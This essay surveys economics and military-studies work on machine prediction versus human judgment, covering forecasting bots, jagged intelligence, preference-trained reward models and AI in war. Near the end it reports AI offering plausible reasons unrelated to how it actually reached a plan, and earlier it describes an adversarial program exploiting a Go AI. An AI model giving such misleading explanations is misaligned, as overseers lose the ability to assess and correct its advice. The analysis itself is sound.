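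Language models offer a third solution. They are trained on a great deal of text about high season, peak prices and the difference between correlation and causation. A current model would very likely answer no if asked whether a hotel should double its winter prices because its expensive nights sell best. It can give a reason that isn't in the spreadsheet, which the machines in the book could not do. A model may also recognize the pneumonia case, because it is now so well known in the field, but a correct answer about a famous example is weak evidence that the model would spot a new one.

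As the car wash tests showed, a model can have read about something and still not think of it. A model given a file of numbers and told to find the most profitable price may overlook seasons in the same way, because the task seems to call for a calculation. Telling it to list possible confounders first may help.

Local facts are a harder problem. Suppose the hotel was full one February because the only other hotel in town had closed for repairs. The manager remembers this, but she never wrote it down because everyone working there knew. The machine couldn't learn it from general reading about hotels. If the machine treats that February as normal, it will recommend prices that are too high the next year, and its reasoning will look fine to anyone who wasn't there.

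So the book's warning still holds, but in fewer cases than in 2018. The danger is greatest when the data include people's decisions but not their reasons, the machine's advice will change such decisions, and nobody can safely test the advice first.

### Rare events

The book's advice to rely on people when data are scarce has held up less well. The forecasting site Metaculus tests this by asking people and AI systems about one-time events. Its seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, has about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of who will win an upcoming Nepali election.

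In early 2026, professional forecasters still made better predictions than the best bots built around language models. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 of these bots, which made predictions on 297 questions. The ten best had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, where any score above zero beats the average participant. Hobbyists built seven of those ten. Switching between search services made no noticeable difference to how well bots predicted.

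Results in the Cup were similar. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551 in summer 2025, and one built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026. The bots did less well than these ranks suggest, because many entrants answered only a few questions. Among those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the Claude bot came 33rd out of 54.

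By the middle of the year, Astral Codex Ten expected the best AI systems to match the best human forecasters within about six months. A few of those forecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the bots. This makes it hard to argue that people are generally better at predicting events with few precedents.

These contests don't test unknown knowns, though. Each question defines what counts as a yes, both sides can read the same news, and nobody needs background knowledge such as why one February was unusual. The forecasters also don't act on their predictions. Predicting who will win an election is like estimating how full a rival's hotel is. A party considering a new policy has to predict how its own change would affect its vote, as a hotel does when it considers changing something. A bot could be excellent at the first kind of prediction and still be misled by old data on the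 second. It is also debatable how rare these events are, since each election happens once but there have been thousands of others to learn from.

### Walking across a bridge with uneven spans

If machines now do well on many problems where data are scarce, the four categories are less help in deciding when to trust one. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) instead starts from what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called "jagged intelligence", the way language models do well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same. Gans asks what this unevenness means for someone who has to decide whether to rely on a model but can't see where it is reliable.

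He imagines the possible tasks as a river and the model's knowledge as a bridge across it. The supports are tasks that the model can answer correctly. Between them it has to fill in the answer from what it knows on either side, and its answers get less reliable farther from a support. Suppose the spans between the supports alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

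0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

If the walker can accept an average gap of up to 6 meters, the engineer's figure of 5 wrongly suggests that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Similarly, a bus passenger who arrives at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one. In Gans's full model, the supports are scattered at random, and the average gap a user experiences is twice the average gap between supports. A test that counts every gap equally will therefore make the AI model look better than it is in use.

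Gans also gives a formula for the error. For a task at distance a from one support and b from the other, the expected squared error is

error = (a × b) / (a + b)

In the middle of a 2-meter span this is 0.5, and in the middle of an 8-meter span it is 2. Over a whole span, the average error is one-sixth of its length. The value of relying on the model is

value = 1 − error / q

where q is how much error the user can tolerate, and a value of 0 means that the user would do just as well without the model. For a user with a tolerance of 1, relying on the model for everything is worth 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13 per task. It would be better not to use it at all.

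Now suppose the user can see where the supports are and uses the model only on the short spans, which make up 20% of the tasks. Each of these tasks is worth 1 − 2/6 on average, which comes to about +0.13 over all tasks. The model makes the same errors as before, but it has gone from harmful to useful because the user knows when not to use it, which Gans calls calibration.

Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The average span falls to 2.5 meters, and the average a walker experiences falls to 3.4. The walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the unevenness is unchanged. This may be why models with much better test scores can still make surprising mistakes. But the errors are smaller everywhere, and for the same user, relying on the model for everything is now worth about +0.43 per task. No point on the bridge exceeds the user's tolerance any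 more, so the user gains nothing from knowing where the supports are.

That result holds only if people keep using the better model for the same kind of work. If they move on to decisions where they can tolerate half as much error, relying on it blindly is worth −0.13 again. People seem likely to do this, since a tool's success encourages them to give it harder jobs.

The unevenness persists because Gans assumes that improvements do not change how the supports are spread. Developers who know where a model is weak can do better. In the example, adding one support in the middle of each 8-meter span would reduce the experienced average to 3.6 meters. That is nearly as good as doubling all the supports, and it requires half as many new ones. Gans treats this as a separate kind of improvement, which he calls regularity.

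Users have to discover the weak spots by trial and error, and Gans shows that this can be slow when tasks differ in many ways at once. The programmers in METR's second trial who chose work that suited the AI had presumably learned some of these weak spots already. Users would learn them faster if the model signalled its own uncertainty, even if the signal was noisy.

Gans's model does not cover the hotel's mistake, because all of its supports are sound and the machine goes wrong only between them. The hotel had plenty of data at a price of 200. On a map that shows only prices, charging 200 in February falls on a support, so a confidence score based on those data would be high. The gap appears only on a map that includes the season. The manager can spot it without a formula if someone asks her before the price changes, because she only has to remember that the hotel has never charged 200 in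 February.

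## Why can judgment not simply be programmed in advance?

A perfect forecast of bookings would still leave the hotel manager with a decision. Suppose the machine is certain that raising the price this February will bring in a little more money but lose a couple who have come every winter for twenty years. Someone still has to work out what the couple's loyalty is worth. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides a decision into two parts. Prediction gives each outcome a probability, and judgment gives its consequences a value. (Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have applied the same distinction to war.)

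The three economists often use the example of credit card fraud, as in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). A bank that knew for certain whether a payment was fraudulent would have an easy choice. A bank that is unsure has to compare the costs of two mistakes. If refusing a genuine payment costs A and approving a fraudulent one costs B, the bank should refuse when

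chance of fraud > A / (A + B)

If refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank 20 (A) and allowing a fraudulent one costs it 180 (B), the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. But if the customer is stranded abroad and would close her account in anger, A might be 60, which raises the threshold to 25%. A better fraud detector improves the estimate of the chance of fraud, but it doesn't help the bank determine A or B.

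People can often write such values down. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that self-driving vehicles became possible because it is fairly easy to say what a vehicle should do in each situation, once a machine can predict the situation. They use "judgment" for the cases where nobody can describe the values beforehand. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they acknowledge that this defines judgment negatively, as an intervention that people cannot describe. The definition also guarantees that nobody can program judgment, because a value no longer counts as judgment once someone has programmed it. It is more useful to ask how much of what people value stays out of the program, and why.

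Some judgment is tacit, and some is too much trouble to work out in advance. The economist Jean Tirole, whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, points out that two companies signing a contract may not think about a rise in the price of oil, even though they could easily foresee it. Planning for every unlikely event takes more effort than it is worth. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will therefore handle the most common situations, because somebody has worked out what to do in them, and also the rarest and least predictable, because a fixed default does as well there as anything else. People would be most useful in between. If so, the most complex work is not necessarily the safest from automation.

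### A wedding with and without a weather forecast

The 2018 paper contains a small model of when judgment is worth having. Imagine a wedding planner who has to choose between a hall and a garden. The hall is safe and worth S whatever the weather. The garden is worth R in sunshine and r in rain, which are equally likely. Let S be 6, R be 10 and r be 0. The garden is worth 5 on average, so without a forecast she books the hall and gets 6. With a perfect forecast, she uses the garden on sunny days and the hall on rainy ones, which is worth

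½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8

Families also have reasons that no forecast covers. With probability ρ/2 there is a hidden opportunity that raises the value of a sunny garden by D, perhaps because the bride's late father planted it. With the same probability there is a hidden cost that lowers the value by D, perhaps because her grandmother's wheelchair can't cross the lawn. If ρ is 0.4 and D is 6, one family in five would value a sunny garden at 16 and another one in five at 4. The average is still 10, so a planner who never notices these things will choose as before. In this model, judgment is the ability to notice them, and the paper treats noticing opportunities and noticing costs as separate skills.

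When the planner has no forecast, learning about the father changes her decision. The garden is then worth ½ × 16 + ½ × 0 = 8, which is 2 more than the hall. This happens at one wedding in five, so perfect skill at spotting opportunities adds an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per wedding. Learning about the wheelchair adds nothing, because she would have booked the hall anyway.

A perfect forecast reverses this. On a sunny day she is already using the garden, so learning about the father changes nothing. Learning about the wheelchair makes her move to the hall, which is worth 6 instead of 4. Half the days are sunny and one family in five has such a problem, so this skill adds ½ × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 on average.

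| Planner's skill | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Notices neither | 6 | 8 |
| Notices every hidden opportunity | 6.4 | 8 |
| Notices every hidden cost | 6 | 8.2 |

Judgment is useful only when it changes the decision. A forecast of sun makes the planner more willing to choose the garden, so she needs someone to point out possible problems and no longer needs anyone to persuade her to choose it. If the forecast works with probability e and is otherwise silent, spotting opportunities is worth 0.4 × (1 − e) and spotting problems is worth 0.2 × e.

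A planner with both skills adds 0.4 without a forecast and only 0.2 with a perfect one, so better prediction has halved the value of her judgment. This is easy to miss, because the economists' more popular writing stresses how much judgment will matter as prediction gets cheaper. In the 2018 model, better prediction raises the value of someone equally good at both only if

S − r > 2 × (R − S)

which means that the possible loss from taking the risk is more than twice the possible gain. Here the two sides are 6 and 8. If rain made the garden so miserable that it was worth −3, they would be 9 and 8, and a perfect forecast would raise the value of her judgment from 0.1 to 0.2.

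Agrawal and colleagues also assume in their model that the planner never imagines a problem that isn't there, although they acknowledge that human judgment has biases. With a perfect forecast, a correct warning about the garden gains 2, but a false alarm at an ordinary sunny wedding loses 4. Following her warnings is therefore worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of them are correct.

### Decisions that nobody watches

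So far the planner has had only one decision to consider. People with many decisions have to choose which ones to watch, and the 2018 paper shows that it can make sense to leave some to a machine even when their own input would help.

Suppose she has two weddings on different days, both with perfect forecasts. At the first, D is 6 and catching every hidden cost is worth 0.2, as before. At the second, D is 9 and catching every hidden cost is worth 0.5. If she concentrates on one wedding, she catches every hidden cost there. If she divides her attention, she catches only 60% of them at each, which is worth 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.42 in total. Concentrating on the second is worth 0.5, so she leaves the first to the forecast, although even her divided attention would have improved that wedding by 0.12.

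The planner is still officially in charge of both weddings. The economists borrow a distinction between formal and real authority from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who wrote in 1997 about managers too busy to check their subordinates. The planner has formal authority over the first wedding, but the forecast has real authority because it alone determines what happens. This amounts to delegating the decision to the machine, even if no rule gives it that power.

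If high-stakes decisions become more common, the person in the model leaves more of the smaller ones to the machine to concentrate better on the rest. A more complicated world can therefore give machines effective control of more kinds of decision. Better prediction can have the same effect, but only under certain conditions.

The planner's choice is sensible because in the model she knows how large D is at each wedding. In practice she would have to guess. The spreadsheet called "budget_old" looked like the least important file in Priya's folder, so anyone deciding where to focus would have skipped it. People probably divide their attention less well than the planner does in the model, especially when what they are missing is an unknown known.

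Workers may also make less effort to learn about a decision if an AI usually makes it, according to a 2020 paper by Susan Athey and others that Catalini and colleagues summarize. An organization may then do better to leave the decision with people, or even to delay making the AI more reliable, although the AI predicts better than they do.

One remedy is to have other machines check the decisions that people don't. This is getting cheap, but Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, warns that adding checks does not add a proportionate amount of evidence. He cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together gave about as much information as two independent judges. If all nine overlook the question of wheelchairs, adding a tenth is unlikely to help.

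### Prat's comment

In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), the economist Andrea Prat largely agrees with the 2019 paper. He writes that almost all economists assume decision-makers already know what each outcome is worth, an assumption he considers highly unrealistic.

Prat gives the example of university admissions. An AI system trained on past students' records could predict an applicant's grades fairly well, although those records cover only people who got in and chose to come. But the university does not know how admitting people with high grades affects its long-term reputation and finances, which depend on whether its graduates turn out to be inspiring, successful and ethical. Prat doubts that AI can predict that effect.

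Prat adds two complications. First, people adapt to the system. Applicants already pay consultants to find out what universities want, and fraudsters will change their methods once a bank installs a new detector. Nobody has data on how people will behave under a system that does not exist yet, so the university has to reason about it. Second, good judgment is hard to reward. A university can easily reward an admissions director for students' grades, but these may have little to do with what it wants. Its reputation in thirty years is closer to the real goal, but a reward that depends on it will hardly motivate the director. Prat suggests that as prediction gets cheaper, organizations should put more weight on rewarding judgment.

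His example seems to contain two questions. Whether students with high grades go on to do well is a question of fact, and decades of alumni records might help a machine answer it. How far a university should prefer ethical graduates to rich ones is a question of value. The economists' "judgment" covers both, so some of what these papers call judgment is prediction that nobody has attempted yet. The bank's judgment also includes a question of fact, because the cost of refusing a genuine customer depends partly on whether she will leave, and the bank could estimate that from what earlier customers did.

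### Machines that learn what people value

Agrawal and colleagues raised a stronger objection to their own argument in 2018. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a drawback missing from its data, the machine gets another example to learn from. If enough families move a wedding indoors for a grandmother's sake, the machine may stop recommending the garden to similar families. Prediction would then have replaced a piece of judgment that nobody had described.

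However, the examples will be one-sided, because a planner with a good forecast overrules it only to avoid problems. The machine gets no examples of her spotting an opportunity. The economists suggest that a machine might sometimes have to withhold its prediction to reveal what people would do without it.

They give three other limits. Workers may sabotage the training if they expect the machine to replace them, and the later survey by Cullen and colleagues found that workers did withhold data for this reason. Some people will not share private information. Some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to learn from. The election example is now weaker, because forecasting bots have since largely closed the gap with people on questions about single elections. The rare case in which a family has an unusual reason is harder for a machine to learn, because no newspaper reports it.

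*Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), published the following year, describes companies already doing something similar. A&K Robotics fitted sensors and a motor to ordinary cleaning machines, recorded people operating them, and trained a model to choose the same path. The operators did not have to specify how bad it was to scratch a wall or miss a corner.

The 2018 paper nevertheless called judgment "uniquely human" at the time, on the grounds that no machine could work out the payoffs. The 2019 paper made an exception for some rudimentary experiments in closed environments. One such experiment dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips.

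Developers now use the same approach to train language models. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers in a way that fits those choices. In the usual version,

chance that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(score 2 − score 1))

so an answer that leads by one point should win about 73% of the time. The scores are a rough estimate of what people value, worked out from their choices without anyone having to explain them. Spangher and colleagues' finding that a small model could predict preferences that written criteria missed points the same way. As a claim about what machines can do, "uniquely human" is no longer true.

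Machines are better at learning what people in general value than what one person values. Researchers test this with "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, cite a project with 1,052 people in which the twins matched people's survey answers 86% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But much of that accuracy may come from knowing what most people say. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built on rich personal data scored 0.748 for accuracy, twins given only demographic facts such as age scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Wang and colleagues found that twins could reproduce the average result of an experiment while revealing little about which people differed from it. *Large Language Models as Digital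 Twins* (2026) reports much the same for personality questionnaires, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

This weakness matters a great deal in the wedding model because the planner already knows that a sunny garden is worth 10 on average, and her judgment helps only when she notices which families are different. Still, a twin answering a questionnaire faces a harder test than a model that can ask the couple questions. Many examples from one person may also help. *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) describes an AI copy editor that the publisher Every is training on past suggestions by its editor Kate Lee, with 30,027 edits to work with. Few people have such a large record of their decisions, and no couple has one for weddings.

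The economists' more recent paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), argues that automating a task means fixing the judgment before the task begins, while a person can adapt along the way. Suppose a designer has an 80% chance, after each improvement to a product, of seeing another one worth making. She will make 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 improvements on average. If fixed rules reduce that chance by a tenth, to 72%, the average falls to 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6. If the automated system is also a tenth less likely to choose the right action for each opportunity, it achieves only about 58% of what she would, so it has to be much cheaper or more reliable to be worth using. The paper concludes that better AI tools may make full automation less attractive, because they help the flexible person more.

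That conclusion depends on the gap staying the same as AI improves. Catalini and colleagues object that the gap will shrink, because agents increasingly learn as they go and can simulate the results of different actions. Current language models already do not fit the idea of fixed judgment well. A model that reads in an email that the grandmother uses a wheelchair may well suggest the hall, although nobody wrote a rule about wheelchairs. It cannot do this if everyone in the family knows about the wheelchair and nobody mentions it.

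Catalini and colleagues think the lasting limit is the time people have to check what machines do. Someone who can recognize good work from one agent cannot do it for a hundred at once. They present this as a departure from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, but it is close to the 2018 paper's point about attention.

### Who has the right to decide?

In 2025, Agrawal still argued that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). If he means that machines cannot estimate how people would weigh them, preference training is good evidence against him. His claim is stronger if he means that only people should do the weighing. The economists' models cannot settle who should do it, because they assume a human decision-maker. Kasy (2026) notes in *Review Microeconomics of AI* that Gans's textbook makes this assumption throughout,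 treating AI as a source of information for people.

Bail decisions show the difference between prediction and judgment. A judge has to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime, then weigh that risk against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Agrawal and colleagues describe simulations by Jon Kleinberg and others in which better predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Somebody has to choose between these options. A model might predict very accurately which one most voters would prefer, which would be useful to know, but that would not give the model or the company that made it the right to choose. American law gives that decision to a human judge.

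Hill calls this last step authorization, meaning that someone with the right to commit an organization decides whether the grounds are good enough. More computing power cannot supply that right. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes the same point about science, where agents can improve the analysis behind a decision but an institution has to provide the authority.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, uses this point to argue against the economists. Models already rank job applicants, draft diagnoses and write peer reviews, so he says that competent-looking judgment is now abundant and legitimacy is scarce. A doctor still has to sign the prescription, even if a model made the diagnosis. He is probably right about legitimacy, but judgment can look competent to people who lack the relevant context, as a recommendation to use the garden would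 to anyone who has not met the grandmother.

People can have authority over decisions without approving each one. A bank can authorize software to refuse payments so that customers don't have to wait for a person to review each one. But the bank should know what it has authorized. If an engineer sets the threshold at 10% because it worked well in testing, she has also decided how much it matters when a genuine customer is stranded abroad without a working card, and she may not have realized it.

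## Why is war a hard case?

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) extends the economists' split between prediction and judgment to military decisions. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which match the steps of what military writers call the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Suppose a drone films trucks parked under trees near a village. The film is the data. A program works out that the trucks are probably carrying rockets, which is the prediction. Somebody weighs the danger from the rockets against the danger to the villagers, which is the judgment. Firing or holding fire is the action, and the drone's film of what happens next is new data. In a real headquarters the steps overlap, but separating them makes it easier to see which one a new machine takes over.

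Armies have automated the cycle piece by piece. Engines and long-range guns took over much of the action, satellites and sensors took over much of the data collection, and AI is now taking over prediction. Each change made more work for people elsewhere. Guided weapons let smaller forces hit exactly what they aimed at, so people had to choose targets much more carefully. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the same from AI, and their longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes that it will make people in war more important. Georgia Tech quotes Lindsay asking when militaries will automate judgment too, and whether some parts of it cannot be automated.

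### Four combinations of data and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard it is to say what one wants:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

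A machine can order truck tires for an army because the army knows how many its trucks wear out and everyone agrees they need replacing. Planning a campaign is harder because the data are poor and people disagree about what they want. Intelligence work has plenty of material, but the labels giving its source and date may be missing or misleading, and a change of mission can make all of it irrelevant.

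Targeting is dangerous to hand over to a machine because it can look easy. A machine that has seen few rocket trucks may fire at a farmer's truck, but people may be tempted to delegate the task because the instruction "Destroy the rocket trucks and nothing else" is so clear.

When people can settle the judgment in advance, a senior officer can make one decision and have machines apply it everywhere. Otherwise, more of the judgment falls to junior soldiers on the spot. Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow General Charles Krulak's phrase "the strategic corporal" for a junior soldier whose small decisions have large political effects. With AI, such a soldier also has to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, and sometimes reprogram the system.

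A task's place in the table can also change during a war. Supply is the standard example of work that suits a machine, but years of peacetime delivery records are little help in planning a route once the enemy starts blowing up bridges.

### An enemy who changes the problem

An enemy in war tries to mislead the army's software, which no guest did in the hotel pricing example. Suppose that in last year's records, 90 of every 100 trucks driving at night without lights were military. A program learns this pattern, and the army starts attacking such trucks. The enemy notices and starts moving its rockets by day, among the farm traffic. Most of the trucks still driving without lights now belong to smugglers and frightened civilians, and perhaps 10 in 100 are military. Until someone corrects the program, it will still report 90% confidence that such a truck is military. The hotel could find its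 mistake with a small experiment, but the enemy will also respond to whatever an experiment leads the army to do.

Goldfarb and Lindsay list other ways an enemy can change the problem. It can feed false data to the machines or pursue unexpected aims. If better prediction makes targeting more efficient, the enemy can make the targets more controversial, for instance by parking rockets beside a school. It can also attack human judgment by setting allies against each other or disputing the rules an army fights under. Goldfarb and Lindsay speculate that wars fought with AI could drag on without a clear result, whereas many writers expect AI to make wars faster.

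A better machine may not solve this problem. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) cites an example from Go. By 2023, Go programs had been far stronger than any human for years, yet an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a trick that a human opponent would probably have noticed. Another program had found the weakness by playing against the Go program and searching for ways to beat it. Researchers later trained Go programs to resist the trick, but new attacks beat those programs too. War should give an enemy far more chances to exploit such weaknesses, because it lacks Go's fixed rules and fully visible board.

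Hunter and Bowen also mention a 2020 contest in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. They cite Goldfarb and Lindsay's point that a simpler threat fooled the program because the program had adapted too closely to complicated ones.

People are easy to fool as well. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main landing in France would come near Calais. A current language model's training data includes accounts of this, and the model might flag a decoy sooner than a tired officer would. So deception alone is not a reason to prefer human commanders. But officers differ, while an army may use one model everywhere, so a trick that works once will work everywhere until someone catches it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the US military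 plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. An enemy may be able to practice deceiving these models on their public versions.

Even without deception, the necessary information is often unavailable. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, lists several reasons, including corrupted data, legal limits on collecting information, and secrecy rules that keep one office's information from another. Without the right clearance, even a brilliant analyst faces the same limits as an AI system.

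### Why success in business may not carry over

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that AI's successes in business depend on institutions that people rarely notice. A ride-hailing company can automate routes and billing because it has standard maps, records of huge numbers of trips, and customers who mostly accept the same rules. War tends to begin where shared rules have failed. Wars are also rare, so AI has few to learn from, and each differs from the last.

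Lindsay finds a precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels and published his reasons in 1985. He argued that the software would have to include assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it had to work. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and Parnas described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to make repairs. A nuclear war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short to fix the software.

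Parnas's point about time is weaker today because an AI agent might write a repair in minutes, though a person or an AI would first have to work out what had gone wrong. His other two points don't depend on programming skill.

Lindsay still sees uses for AI in the military. Every war has some rules, and armies are institutions with forms, drills and standard procedures. He expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic tasks, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis.

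Armed forces now use AI much closer to the fighting. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran (CNAS 2026). AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and put together the strikes. A large military chooses its targets partly through lists, reviews and approvals, which is the kind of process Lindsay expects AI to handle well, so this is weaker evidence against him than it may seem.

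The number of strikes does not show whether they hit the right things or helped to achieve the war's aims. Lindsay warns that when goals are unclear, armies fall back on measuring their own activity. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders have worked through their target list and start demanding more, and the question becomes how fast people can generate new targets. A machine that helps them do this will look very successful if armies measure activity. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an introduction to a set of papers on business strategy, similarly predicts that AI will enter companies' strategy work where results are easiest to measure, not where the reasoning is deepest.

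Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, think war has increasingly become a fight with a one-dimensional digital picture of the enemy. A rocket truck is easy to include in such a picture. How long the enemy's population will tolerate the war is much harder to include, although it may decide the outcome.

### Reading a situation

In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Peter Denning and John Arquilla, who writes on military strategy, describe a related difficulty. They say a machine lacks what philosophers call the "background of obviousness" because people find these things too obvious to state. They also argue that a neural network cannot adapt to a new situation during combat, because its rules are fixed after training and retraining is too slow.

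This second argument is now much weaker. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed, but it can immediately use new information in its context. If an officer types in that a ceasefire began at noon, the model can use that in its next answer. The model has also learned much of the obvious background from its training text, though it sometimes fails to use that knowledge.

AI systems can also lack local knowledge. Suppose everyone at a checkpoint knows that on Fridays the men from the next village drive to the cemetery in a long line of trucks, but nobody has entered this into the system. On video, the procession looks like a military convoy. A better model might flag the possibility of an innocent explanation, and a soldier could supply it in seconds, but only if the query reaches someone at the checkpoint before anyone fires.

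Denning and Arquilla want people to do the tasks that depend on context and machines to do the ones that depend on speed. As support, they cite "freestyle" chess, in which teams of people and programs often beat programs playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner generally adds little. But a chess program can see the whole position, so its human partner never had any private information to contribute. The soldier at the checkpoint does have private information, and it would be just as useful to a much better program.

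Hunter and Bowen argue that more data or computing power will not produce an AI general, because command depends on abduction and machine learning does only induction. Induction generalizes from past cases, while abduction, or inference to the best explanation, looks for whatever would account for something puzzling. If Hunter and Bowen are right, intelligence work faces the same problem. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published by the CIA, calls abduction the most commonly used kind of inference in that field.

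Take a bridge where the enemy has suddenly halved its guard. In seven of ten earlier cases, a smaller guard meant that the enemy was withdrawing, and in three it meant an ambush. Induction therefore suggests a withdrawal. Then a scout reports fresh footprints leading into the woods beside the bridge. If such footprints appear in 10% of withdrawals and 60% of ambushes, then

chance of ambush = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

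A computer can easily do this sum, but it is harder to think of an ambush in the first place and to see that the footprints matter. Erik Larson, whose book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* prompted Hunter and Bowen's article, told TechTalks in *Abductive inference* that such probability models are "variants of induction" and not real abduction.

This no longer seems right as a description of what machines can do. A current language model that received the two reports would very likely mention an ambush without being asked about one. Programmers regularly ask such models why some software has crashed, and get plausible explanations to test. The model may only be reusing explanations that people have written down, but officers also learn about ambushes from books. A system trained on past cases is not necessarily limited to counting them. Ranking the explanations is still difficult when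 the enemy is doing something new, because nobody then has a reliable figure like the 60% above, and guessing it is hard for people too.

Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability an even bigger obstacle. A question is undecidable if no computer program can answer every case of it correctly. Hunter and Bowen cite a proof that even the card game *Magic: The Gathering* raises such questions, and war is surely more complicated. But the proof only rules out a program that always finds the answer, so a program could still play cards, or command an army, better than people do.

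### How good is a commander's intuition?

Critics who raise these objections all compare the machine with a commander who reads situations well. Gerras and Hill (2025), who teach at the US Army War College, doubt that many such commanders exist. They argue that the United States should plan its research on the assumption that human intuition has no built-in advantage over AI, and then test that assumption.

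Some people believe that humans have spiritual access to the truth, but Gerras and Hill set this aside because no test could refute it. Others trust the gut feelings that evolution gave us, but these have well-known biases, and many military leaders have followed them to disaster.

Expert intuition is a better candidate. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and others who make fast decisions. An experienced firefighter looks over a fire, remembers a similar one, and checks whether what worked then would work now. If not, she moves on to the next idea. This is fast and often very effective. But Paul Meehl, another psychologist, compared the predictions of clinical experts with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better.

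Daniel Kahneman's account of when to trust an expert's intuition helps to reconcile the two. It requires an environment regular enough to learn from, a lot of practice in it, and quick, clear feedback. War rarely meets these conditions, which makes intuition unreliable in the situations where commanders are expected to depend on it most. Few officers see many battles, circumstances keep changing, and a bad decision may kill the person who would have learned from it.

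This is a strong argument against trusting commanders but a weaker one for trusting machines, because machines also need regularity and feedback. Gerras and Hill reply that an AI can survive its mistakes and learn from them more easily, but that is true only if someone discovers the mistakes. If the army destroys a farmer's truck and nobody visits the site, the army will record another destroyed rocket truck, and training on those records will make the same mistake more likely.

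They have a stronger case when they say that the usual objection about sparse data rests on an outdated picture of AI. Older systems often needed thousands of examples of a task. A language model can often manage with a few examples in its context, or none, because it draws on its general training. The success of forecasting bots on one-time events supports this claim. But "sparse data" can mean that there are few similar cases or that a particular fact is missing, such as where the enemy moved its rockets last night. General training helps a great deal with the shortage of cases. It may also help a model guess the missing fact, but it will not reveal it.

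### Plans that commanders do not understand

AI might also find good strategies that officers would reject. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, compare this with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863 in the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant planned to march deep into enemy territory, abandon his supply lines and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted defeat but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Their modern example is a move AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a turning point in the game.

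Hill and Blair expect an AI's most creative plans to be the hardest to understand. The AI may offer a reason that sounds good but has little to do with how it reached the plan. Commanders would then have to follow advice they cannot assess or risk losing to an enemy who follows such advice.

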